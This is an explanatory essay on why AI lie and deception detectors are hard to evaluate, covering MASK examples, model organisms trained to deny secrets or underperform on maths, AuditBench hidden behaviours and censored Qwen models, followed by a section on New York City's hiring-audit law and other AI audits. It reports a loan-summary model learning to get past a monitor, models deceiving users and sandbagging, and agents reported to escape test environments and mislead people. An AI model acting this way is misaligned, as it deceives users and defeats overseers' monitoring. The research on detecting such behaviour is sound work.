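Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, examine this problem for AI in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honest, and that three ambiguities make such examples hard to get.

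To label an example of deception, a researcher has to decide whether the behaviour is a reflex or a strategy. An opossum fools predators by playing dead, but does so by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. The model may have been planning to get past the monitor, or it may just have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities harshly, and the summaries would look the same either way. To tell the difference, a researcher has to change the situation. For example, if a dog whines to be let into the garden and keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it,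 it has probably learned a trick and is not reasoning about the owner's beliefs.

Role-play causes a different difficulty. MASK, a well-known honesty benchmark, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent whose facility has had a security breach. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice. MASK's procedure would label this answer dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing fiction, and a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying to anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. They acknowledge that the question itself may have made Gemini think about realism, so its guesses don't prove that it saw the scene as fiction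 while answering.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then had great difficulty convincing it otherwise. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. If Gemini sincerely believed it was Qwen, its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie.

Labels can be wrong even when all the relevant facts are in the prompt. In another MASK case, a church has rodents and a visitor asks whether the staff know. The model admitted to a "minor pest issue" but invented reassuring details, including that the animals were nowhere near the sanctuary. MASK counted the reply as honest because the model had not denied the one fact the benchmark checks. An AI rater that read the whole conversation called the reply deceptive, and Smith and colleagues often found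 the rater more convincing than MASK's labels. But if they made the rater's verdicts the ground truth, the rater would score 100% by definition.

The underlying difficulty is working out what a model believes. Observers can guess an animal's goal, usually food or safety, and infer its belief from what it does, but with a language model they know neither the goal nor the belief. In a plain conversation, the model also takes no actions apart from its statements, so there is no other behavior that could show it didn't mean what it said.

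### Scoring a perfect detector against bad labels

Suppose a tester has 1,000 replies and has labelled 200 of them wrongly. A perfect detector disagrees with all 200 wrong labels, so it appears to be 80% accurate. More generally, if a detector is right on a share a of the replies, the labels are wrong on a share e, and the two kinds of error are unrelated,

apparent accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

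A detector that is 90% accurate would then appear to be 74% accurate. As with a proxy for ethnicity, a tester could correct for this only with true labels for at least a sample of the data.

The detector's errors may well be related to the errors in the labels. If the labellers counted all role-play as lying, and a developer trained a detector on the same assumption, that detector would match every label and appear to be 100% accurate, although its true accuracy would be 80%. A perfect detector would score only 80% against the same labels, so a buyer comparing the two scores would choose the worse detector. The deepfake recordings labelled with the help of existing detectors carry the same risk.

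Bad labels may also explain some disappointing results, such as the poor transfer of lie detectors to the wrong-option lies in Liars' Bench. In an earlier version of these questions, the user said they planned to build a bioweapon. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong option and then told the user it had done so to disrupt the plan. A model that explains its sabotage is hardly deceiving the user, so a detector that correctly classified such replies as honest would be scored as wrong.

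### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways of getting better labels and think that all of them help but none is enough.

Researchers could build a detector that flags statements the model believes to be false, regardless of its intentions. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and an investigator could ask a model suspected of deception direct questions and check the answers. But the labeller still has to know what the model believes, and role-play and changed beliefs still complicate the labelling.

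A year later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used a more precise version of this approach in *Telling FIBS*. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly establishes it, the model says so when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Almost all of their 163,016 training transcripts rely on evidence in the conversation or on well-known facts. If a search tool returns one thing and the model tells the user the opposite, anyone can label the reply without looking inside the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on another AI model's judgement under a similar definition. An error rate that low is plausible for such cases, but it is weak evidence of how accurately lies can be labelled when the conversation doesn't expose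 them.

One way to label the data is to read the chain of thought that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly clear. But deception that the model does not write down gets labelled "honest", so a tester cannot tell a detector of deception from a detector of written plans to deceive. More capable models may also need to write less, or may learn to keep signs of deception out of the text.

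Researchers can train a model to hold a known belief and to deny holding it. They still have to check that the training produced the belief and not just a habit of saying certain words. That check gets harder as they train the model to hide the belief better.

Researchers could also study real incidents. In 2025 Smith and colleagues thought existing models might not deceive strategically in natural settings at all. By October 2026 Hollinsworth and colleagues could cite several recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, broke into outside systems and tried to mislead people. Possible examples of deception are therefore less scarce than they were, but someone still has to decide what each agent believed and intended. An agent's actions may contradict its statements, and real incidents have more possible explanations than laboratory ones.

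A detector trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones, and Smith and colleagues don't rule this out. They argue that nobody can test whether it does without examples of strategic deception, and that a developer needs this evidence before it delays a product because a detector raised an alarm.

Researchers have also suggested a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally good players compete at a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets the detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. Showing that it raises the win rate from 50% to 55% would take about 785 games, which AI players could easily play. But the detector might learn patterns specific to the game instead of learning to detect lies. In Werewolf, where some players are secretly werewolves, a program that only recognised the werewolves would look like a good lie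 detector, so the researchers would have to try the detector on other games too.

### Are planted liars lying?

Despite these doubts, researchers often use model organisms, which are models with a planted property, because the builders are supposed to know whether the property is there. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute question whether they do. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The researchers examined seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One earlier model, trained to believe that the user was a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time in new situations.

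Cooney and colleagues also state that the problem is circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers who train models to lie as test cases can therefore only make models whose lies are detectable somewhere. Cooney and colleagues made the lies detectable in the chain of thought. They trained 13 models to mention a secret in their reasoning and deny it in their answers, and kept only the conversations in which the reasoning clearly showed the belief.

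They then checked whether some of the beliefs affected tasks outside the training data. A model that secretly believes its user is a woman should use feminine endings when it translates into French the user's account of a trip to the bakery. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of such tasks when built on one base model and 78% when built on the other. Models meant to underperform secretly at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths problems. These models are better evidence than earlier ones because the predictions about their behaviour could easily have failed.

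Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that do not read the reasoning. The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The third detector asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model prefers each answer. The table shows median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Guessing scores 0.50 on this measure.

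| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Wrong labels probably don't explain the whole drop. If the honest labels are right, a perfect detector would score 0.65 only if 70% of the supposed lies were not lies. That is hard to believe, because each model had just written down its secret. Badly placed thresholds explain some of the drop. The Apollo probe's AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75.

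An AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues warn that this score is partly an artefact, because they had used the same reasoning to select the cases. A judge that reads it will do well on those cases even if it would do badly on a model whose reasoning did not reveal its secret.

### Newer detectors and a disputed label

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues tried more powerful probes on seven of these models and one model of their own. The probes read several layers and many words at once and were trained on far more data. Their AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, and 81% and 83% on the two gender models. This was a large improvement on the 75% median that Cooney and colleagues had reported for their best probes.

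The test was fairly easy, though. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the chain of thought and honest denials that the monitor cleared. They also tried asking each model whether it had answered truthfully and measuring how close it came to admitting that it hadn't. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, slightly above the 90.8% of one of the best probes, so these models are poor stand-ins for ones that hide their goals well.

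The exception was the model trained to underperform at maths, on which the probe scored only 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that the low score came from a faulty label, because the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone merely asks about it. Part of their evidence came from activation oracles, which are AI models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The probe's score also rose to 93% when they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation.

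This could be a good example of Chang's successive correction, in which a better instrument exposes a mistake in the standard. It could also be an excuse, because if researchers may overrule the label whenever their detector disagrees with it, no result can count against the detector. The oracles are weak support because they read the same activations as the probe and may share its errors. The rise to 93% is stronger evidence, since the score could have stayed the same. It also fits Cooney and colleagues' finding that these models reason about underperforming when they are given an actual maths problem.

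The probe's results for the eighth model depended heavily on which users the model was talking to. The model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denies this if they ask, but it behaves normally with non-paying users. The probe separated its false denials to business customers from honest ones almost perfectly, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to non-paying users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona non-paying users meet "believes" that it has no hidden goal. Whether or not they are right, an auditor who tested only the free version would have found nothing.

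### How the planting affects the test

*AuditBench* is larger, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator various tools and ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best tool, which had a second AI model write many text openings for the tested model to continue.

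Results varied widely around that average. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations, the gains were modest, and they largely disappeared when the researchers had trained the models more strongly against confessing. A developer could therefore make the same auditing tool look excellent or nearly useless by choosing how to plant the behaviour.

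Planted examples may also be too easy to detect because the training that plants them leaves traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models given extra training on one narrow subject. The researchers fed each model random web text and could often identify the subject by comparing its activations on the first few words with those of the original model. One model trained on false facts about baking cakes produced words such as "culinary". An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

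A detector that does well on such models may be picking up traces of the training, which would be absent from a model that lies without being trained to. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed these traces, although in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that several techniques helped auditors uncover what three families of secret-keeping models were hiding. Researchers had trained those models to keep secrets, so it is likewise unclear how much of that success would carry over to models that hide information without such training.

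### Lies that nobody planted for the test

Chinese developers have produced models that are close to a natural case of hidden knowledge, though not for research purposes. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Qwen models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. The same models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge.

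To get ground truth, the researchers had an uncensored model answer each of 90 questions 20 times. They kept facts that appeared at least three times and that another model had checked. Asking the censored model to judge its own answers worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored one. Probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate and took less compute. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same 90 questions and reported AUROC of at least 98% on every model they tried except the smallest.

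These are the best results so far on lies that nobody created to test a detector, and they suggest that some detectors carry over to such lies. The test was easier than real monitoring in two ways. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only answers that an AI judge rated as extremely truthful or extremely deceptive. The labels also record whether an answer is false, not whether the model believed it was false at the time, so a detector could score well by recognising official phrases about Tiananmen without detecting what the model believes.

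A detector's success on political censorship also does not show that it would catch an agent hiding a mistake. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models can represent different types of deception differently, although some types overlap heavily.

### Sepsis and the doctors' judgement

Medicine has had a similar circular problem, and in one case researchers largely solved it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals would like software that predicts it early. Their records seldom state exactly when it began, so developers have computed the labels from measurements. Two earlier studies, for example, counted patients as having the inflammatory response that can precede sepsis if they met two of four criteria: a fast heartbeat, an abnormal temperature, fast breathing or an abnormal white blood cell count.

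The developers then gave the same measurements to the model. Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues point out in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019) that such a model can score well by relearning the rule that produced the labels. Its score therefore doesn't show whether the rule picks out the right patients.

They compare this to testing the law of the lever on a seesaw. The test requires knowing how much the people on the seesaw weigh. If the only scales available are beam balances, the test is circular, because beam balances rely on the same law. A spring scale avoids this problem because it works on a different principle.

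Senior doctors in an intensive care unit in Mannheim filled in a daily questionnaire, recording whether they thought each patient had sepsis. The researchers asked them to use their own judgement rather than apply the guidelines strictly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of doctors agreed at 0.94, but the doctors' labels agreed with labels computed from the official definition at only 0.34. A model trained on the 620 patients with doctors' labels reached an AUROC comparable to that of earlier models trained on much more data.

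The low agreement shows that the choice of labels matters a lot, but not that the doctors were right. The three doctors worked in the same unit and may have shared habits, and they saw many of the measurements the software uses. They could also examine the patients, which gave them information the rule lacked. Some medical studies instead use an outcome such as death as the label, which avoids disputes about diagnosis but tests something narrower.

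### Benchmarks that change their target

Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that the circularity can extend to how the property itself is understood. On this account, researchers build systems that do well on a benchmark, come to understand the capability as whatever the benchmark detects, and then treat the high scores as proof that the systems have it. This differs from contamination, where a model has seen the test, and from Goodhart's law, where people optimise for a measure until it no longer tracks what they care about. In both of those cases, the property that people want to measure stays the same.

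Kalaitzidis's remedy is a four-step audit. The auditor states the claimed capability exactly, identifies the theory behind the claim, works out what a system would need to have that capability, and checks whether the test can tell such a system from one that reaches the same score by other means. He applies this audit to a proposal for AI that learns by itself from experience. The proposal's tests count how many attempts a system needs to learn a task and how many hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level of language. A system could match a human on both without learning the way the proposal describes. He suggests cutting off the feedback from the environment and checking whether learning suffers.

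Kalaitzidis offers one worked example and no experiment, so the claim that benchmarks have reshaped whole capabilities is plausible but unproven. He says his method should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as tests designed his way.

Research on lie detection may be a small example of what he describes. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for knowing falsehoods partly because these are easier to label than deception, and they say that their detectors do not target misleading statements that are true. That is a reasonable choice for researchers. The problem would come if people later took a high score on such data as evidence that a model does not deceive, because a model that misled its users by choosing which true facts to mention would pass.

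### Ways out of the circle

The most familiar way to label data without a reliable detector is to use the labels on which independent methods agree. Suppose two methods each mislabel 20% of replies and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 68% of replies, and about 6% of those labels will be wrong. With a third such method, all three will agree on 52% of replies, and about 1.5% of those labels will be wrong. But if the methods share all their errors, they will agree on every reply and 20% of the labels will be wrong.

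How often two methods agree therefore proves little unless there is a reason to expect them to fail in different ways. A spring scale and a beam balance do fail in different ways, doctors and a formula partly do, and a customer's own statement of ethnicity is independent of a guess from their surname. There is no reason to expect different failures from a judge that reads the chain of thought and labels taken from the chain of thought, because both rely on the same text. Requiring agreement also excludes the 32% of replies on which two methods disagree. These are probably the hard ones, so a detector tested without them will look better than it is.

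Researchers can start by testing a detector on clear-cut cases. Isaac, in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, argues that successful measurement can give limited but true knowledge of stable "fixed points", even though theory and instruments depend on each other. Thermometer makers used melting ice and boiling water as fixed points. For lies, the nearest equivalent is a reply that contradicts a document the model has just read, when nothing suggests that the reply is fiction. A detector that misses many of these replies is unreliable. Catching them is weaker evidence that it works, because detectors that agree on clear-cut cases may disagree on others. Mercury and water thermometers, for example, agree perfectly at 0 and 100 degrees but differ by 24 degrees in between.

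For the cases in between, researchers need predictions that could fail. If a model believes that its user is a woman, it should use feminine endings when it addresses the user in French, even if nobody has mentioned gender. If a detector works, it should help a player win a game that was not in its training data. Researchers have to make each prediction before they see the result, and accept the result even if it contradicts the prediction. Otherwise they can dismiss any failed prediction by deciding that the model never held the belief.

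These methods already work reasonably well for statements that contradict something in the conversation, and less well for planted beliefs. For strategic deception by a capable model that conceals its aims, nobody yet has a set of clear-cut cases to start from. Temperature was an easier case, because water freezes at the same point regardless of who measures it, while one line in a model's instructions can change its apparent beliefs. Even so, about 75 years separated De Luc's mixtures from Regnault's air thermometers. Smith and colleagues do not think the problem is hopeless, since biologists have identified strategic deception in some animals. They are more hopeful about agents that act as well as talk, because an agent's actions can contradict its words.

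## What regulators and auditors can verify

Verifying a claim about an AI system means checking it against evidence that does not depend on trusting the developer. Broader claims require more evidence. For example, an auditor may be able to prove that a chatbot gave one customer false information about a refund, but not be able to tell how often it deceives people.

### From one failure to none

Suppose an auditor suspects that a bank's chatbot gives customers details of other people's accounts. The table lists four claims the auditor might try to verify, from easiest to hardest.

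| Claim | Data the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The chatbot has disclosed someone else's details | One case with a correct label |
| It does so in a given share of test cases | Correct labels for all the test cases, or for a random sample of them |
| It does so in the same share of real conversations | Correct labels for cases that represent real use of the current version |
| It never does so | Every possible input, or an argument from how the system works |

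A single disclosure of a customer's account information proves that a bank's chatbot can leak it, even if the auditor asked a question that no customer would ask or got the disclosure only on the millionth attempt. But chatbots invent things, so the auditor must check the bank's records to make sure that the account is real before labeling the answer a disclosure.

Discrimination between groups is an exception, because one rejected applicant does not show how a hiring program treats women. An auditor usually has to compare rates across groups even to show that a gap exists.

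A chatbot's failure rate in a test may differ considerably from its rate in use. Suppose half of the test questions are in Spanish and half are in English, and the chatbot discloses account details in reply to 4% of the Spanish questions and 0.2% of the English ones. Its failure rate in the test is 2.1%. If only 5% of customers' questions are in Spanish and the rest are in English, its rate in use is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.2%, or 0.39%. An auditor can make this correction only with a record of the share of customers' questions in each language, and only if the test questions in each language resemble the ones customers ask.

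An auditor can sometimes prove that the chatbot never discloses other people's account information by checking its access permissions and training data. If the chatbot has no access to those accounts, and its developer never trained it on them, it has nothing to disclose. No practical number of test questions could prove the same thing. Checking permissions and training data doesn't work for bias or manipulation, because no single permission makes them possible.

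A clean test result can still reduce an auditor's suspicion. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the system has the property, and let s be the probability that the test would reveal it if it were there. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to

p × (1 − s) / (1 − p × s)

If an auditor starts with a 50% probability that a system has an unwanted property, finding no failures on a test with a 95% chance of revealing it lowers that probability to about 5%. If the test has only a 10% chance of revealing the property, the same result lowers the probability only to 47%. The auditor would report "no failures found" in both cases, but the second report is nearly worthless. Auditors can estimate a test's chance of revealing the property by running it on models with planted behaviour, if the system under audit would fail in a similar way.

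### The data auditors could get

Around 2023, many auditors could not get sound data. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 390 tools for AI audits and draws on interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. Difficulty getting data was among the obstacles interviewees mentioned most.

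About half of the tools helped people set or manage standards, for example through statements of principle or checklists. Only about a dozen gave auditors controlled access to a developer's models or data, and companies had built three quarters of those. Auditors therefore often depended on the goodwill of the firm they were auditing, and one interviewee complained that those who got access were "usually the people who are willing to say nice things".

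Auditors who collected their own data faced other risks. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with data donated by volunteers. Interviewees also worried that scraping websites might break computer crime or privacy laws. A government auditor who had already obtained data spent 90% of the work figuring out what the tables and columns meant, and the catalogue contained no tool for this.

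Ojewale and colleagues found their interviewees partly through their own contacts and interviewed only people in North America or Europe. The study is good evidence that these obstacles existed, but not of how common they were.

Reports on advanced models often omit information readers need to judge the auditor's access. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside organisations from 2023 to 2025 on how thoroughly they described the evaluation. Only seven gave even minimal information about the auditors' access to the model and the time, money and computing power they had. Three mentioned how the auditors were chosen or paid, none of them fully.

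These scores measure disclosure, so an auditor who had excellent access but did not mention it would get a zero. But a reader of that report still could not tell how likely the test was to reveal a problem. Some auditors now get extensive access, as METR did at Anthropic.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful case because employers have to publish their audit results. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion have needed an independent audit of the tool every year. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day. The law covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision, such as those whose output counts more than any other criterion.

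The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. Each ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) normally requires auditors to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real candidates. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on other employers' records, so it can get an audit before it has data of its own. An employer that has used the tool may rely on pooled records only if it contributes its own. Auditors may use other data, which the rule calls test data, only if there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant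 bias audit". The published summary must then explain why test data was used and where it came from.

Preferring real records makes sense, but the condition for using other data is vague. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the department has set no standard for statistical significance. Statistical significance also describes a difference between groups rather than a dataset. A perfectly fair tool would rarely produce a significant gap, however many people it assessed. A clearer rule would state the smallest gap that the data must be able to reveal.

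Pooling data across employers makes samples larger but can hide a low impact ratio at one of them. Suppose ten employers each use a tool on 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them select half of each group, while the tenth sets its own requirements and selects 50 men and 20 women. The impact ratio for women at the tenth employer is 0.40. In the pooled data, 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women are selected, so all ten employers can publish a ratio of 0.94.

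For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss disparities among the top scorers. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them come from one group, the other group's chance of an interview is a quarter as high.

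### Small groups and missing answers

A worked example in the city's rule shows why its 2% cutoff for leaving out a group does not solve the problem of small numbers. An employer has scored 168 applicants, four of whom are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the total, so the auditor has to report their ratio. Three of the four scored above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If one of those three had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67.

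In another example, a tool selected seven of 17 Native American women and 52% of white men, the most-selected group. The women's impact ratio, which is their selection rate divided by the men's, was 0.79, just under the 0.8 threshold that US employment guidance uses as a warning sign. Selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. Even if each woman had had the same 52% chance of selection as the men, the tool would have selected seven or fewer about a quarter of the time.

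The audits also exclude people whose race or sex the employer does not know. Ogletree Deakins reports that the city does not let auditors fill these gaps with inferred data. This avoids the errors that distorted the results in North Carolina, but the excluded people may have fared differently from everyone else, and the summary has to include only the number of them.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how much the missing people could matter. If the tool selected k of n known members of a group, and x people are missing, the group's true selection rate lies between

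k / (n + x) and (k + x) / (n + x)

Assuming everyone with missing data is in that group, the ratio is lowest if the tool rejected them all and highest if it selected them all. In the second of the city's examples, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a published ratio of 0.84, and another 250 people have no recorded race or sex. If the other groups' selection rates stay the same, the true ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

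That is too pessimistic, since the 250 are unlikely to all be Black. If their racial make-up matches that of the known applicants, about 38 are Black and the range shrinks to between 0.77 and 0.94, which still includes values on both sides of 0.8.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, who work at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because much of that software may fall outside the law's definition, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

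Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the other 9% used. Some of the test data could not have revealed anything about the tools being audited. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used data that gave every group the same selection rate.

Historical data had problems too. Several companies published results for the same vendor's tools that matched so closely they probably came from the same analysis. Pooled data may explain the match, but readers often could not tell how much of it, if any, came from the company whose website they were on.

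In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Among the impact ratios for which the researchers could calculate a range, 70% would be below 0.8 in the worst case, compared with 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same demographic make-up as the others.

More than half of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit covers many small groups, and some will fall below 0.8 by chance, which weakens this as evidence of discrimination. More than half also reported a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. Auditors apparently disagreed about which group to compare the others with.

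Some companies made claims that their audits could not support. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. At best, such an audit measures selection rates among past applicants whose race and sex the employer had recorded.

### The state's review of enforcement

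The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". City officials reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line did not reach the right department.

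In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt say the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and how companies posted the results. Both work for DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits and so has an interest in the outcome.

The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled of employers that had published an audit, so the review could not show how many employers should have published one but did not. The difference between one problem and 17 shows that two public bodies can reach very different conclusions from the same documents, but it is not an error rate, because the city declined to investigate all the potential violations.

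The city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to examine published audits more carefully and, where appropriate, to ask for demonstrations of the tools. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because applicants seldom know how a tool scored them, and the complaint line was misdirecting most callers.

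Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new division for research and analytics. The commissioner also has subpoena power. If the department subpoenaed the applicant records behind an audit, the new division could recalculate the ratios and check whether a pooled average hid a problem, but it would still lack the race of applicants who never reported it.

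Some improvements would need no new data. Gerchick and colleagues found employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. They recommend that the city keep every audit in one public place, with the tool's version number and the dates of the data.

### Checking documents and procedures

An auditor who cannot get suitable test data can usually still check paperwork. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an audit of an AI system from an audit of its provider's internal controls. For a hiring program, the first would examine how the program ranks people, while the second might cover who approved it, whether anyone monitors it and what happens when an applicant complains.

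European rules currently make procedures easier to check than results. The AI Act calls for both, but by October 2026 only one of its technical standards, on quality management, had been published. Developers can use it to organise their testing, but it doesn't specify how accurate a hiring program must be or how many applicants a test needs. The postponed deadlines give standards bodies more time to answer such questions, but a standard that describes a good test may still not supply the cases needed to run it.

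There is a good argument for checking procedures early, because some evidence is lost for good if nobody records it at the time. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) say such a gap exists when an organisation has too little evidence to make a confident decision about an AI system. In their example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic program and both measure its accuracy at 94%. Hospital A introduced the program in a random order, so it can compare the results with those of the previous standard of care. It also records when doctors overrule the program and watches for changes in its performance. Hospital B let doctors use the program whenever they liked, and has only the accuracy figure.

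The 94% accuracy could mean very little, because if 94% of patients do not have the disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is also 94% accurate. Hospital A could discover this from its comparison, but Hospital B had no comparison group and could not create one afterwards. An inspector who had checked Hospital B's plans before it started could easily have pointed out that the group was missing.

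Srivastava and Sah express the idea as a rule that one should act only if confidence in the decision, given the evidence, exceeds a threshold set in advance. The threshold is higher when a mistake would do more harm. This is reasonable, but they do not say how to calculate the confidence or choose the threshold, so two inspectors could both follow the rule and disagree about Hospital A. The framework is more useful for deciding what evidence to collect than for reaching a verdict.

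McGregor and Hostetler consider reviews of documents and procedures necessary for many systems but not enough to address all potential harms. In one of their invented cases, a firm worries that its product may treat groups unequally. Its reviewers approve the system after confirming that it does not use sensitive characteristics as inputs. But the system uses people's location, which is correlated with those characteristics, and it harms some groups after its release. The reviewers did their job and kept an accurate record, but they could have found the problem only by comparing outcomes across groups, and they had no data for that.

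Reviewing documents also helps little when a system has no documentation. A state audit of New York City's own use of AI found that the city relied on its agencies to report which tools they had (City & State, 2026).

### When compliance records stand in for a test

Records that a company keeps for regulators can look like test results. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines two examples from driverless cars. California has required companies to report the miles they drive and their "disengagements", when a car under test leaves its automated mode. The federal road safety agency requires reports of certain crashes. Both kinds of report are useful for spotting problems, but they can be mistaken for a way to rank companies.

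The federal crash reports do not adjust for distance driven. Suppose company A reports 12 crashes and company B reports 40, but A's cars drove one million miles and B's drove ten million. A's crash rate is then three times B's. Even that comparison could mislead if B drives mostly on quiet suburban roads. Several reports may also describe the same crash. Companies differ in how much they learn about a crash, so the one with the best sensors may appear to have the worst record.

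Disengagements are also an imperfect proxy for accidents. A company that tells its safety drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements than one that lets its cars carry on, but its tests may well be safer.

Lin, Guo and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of what must be true before anyone uses such records to compare systems. It would specify the ability being measured, the event that counts as a failure, the opportunities for failure, the conditions of use, how the company collected the data, and the baseline for comparison. They have not tested whether such statements lead to better decisions. Still, most of the items would have exposed faults in New York's hiring audits, where readers often could not tell whose applicants or which jobs the figures described.

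Waymo's comparison with human drivers meets more of these conditions, but the detailed mileage data comes from Waymo itself. The organisation with the best data usually has the most to gain from a good result, which is a reason to look for another source of data.

### Independent evaluation authorities

McGregor and Hostetler want an AI equivalent of Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested the safety of electrical products since 1894. A buyer who sees its mark on a charger does not need to test the charger. An evaluation authority for hiring programs would keep one set of test data secret from developers and run every product on it. Developers would share the cost of collecting the data, and buyers could compare the results.

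In a hypothetical example, two firms have hiring programs that are fairer than any human recruiter, but they cannot sell them because nobody trusts their figures. One firm pays its auditor a premium to become the authority for the whole market. The industry adopts that auditor's test, and the firm gains a first-mover advantage.

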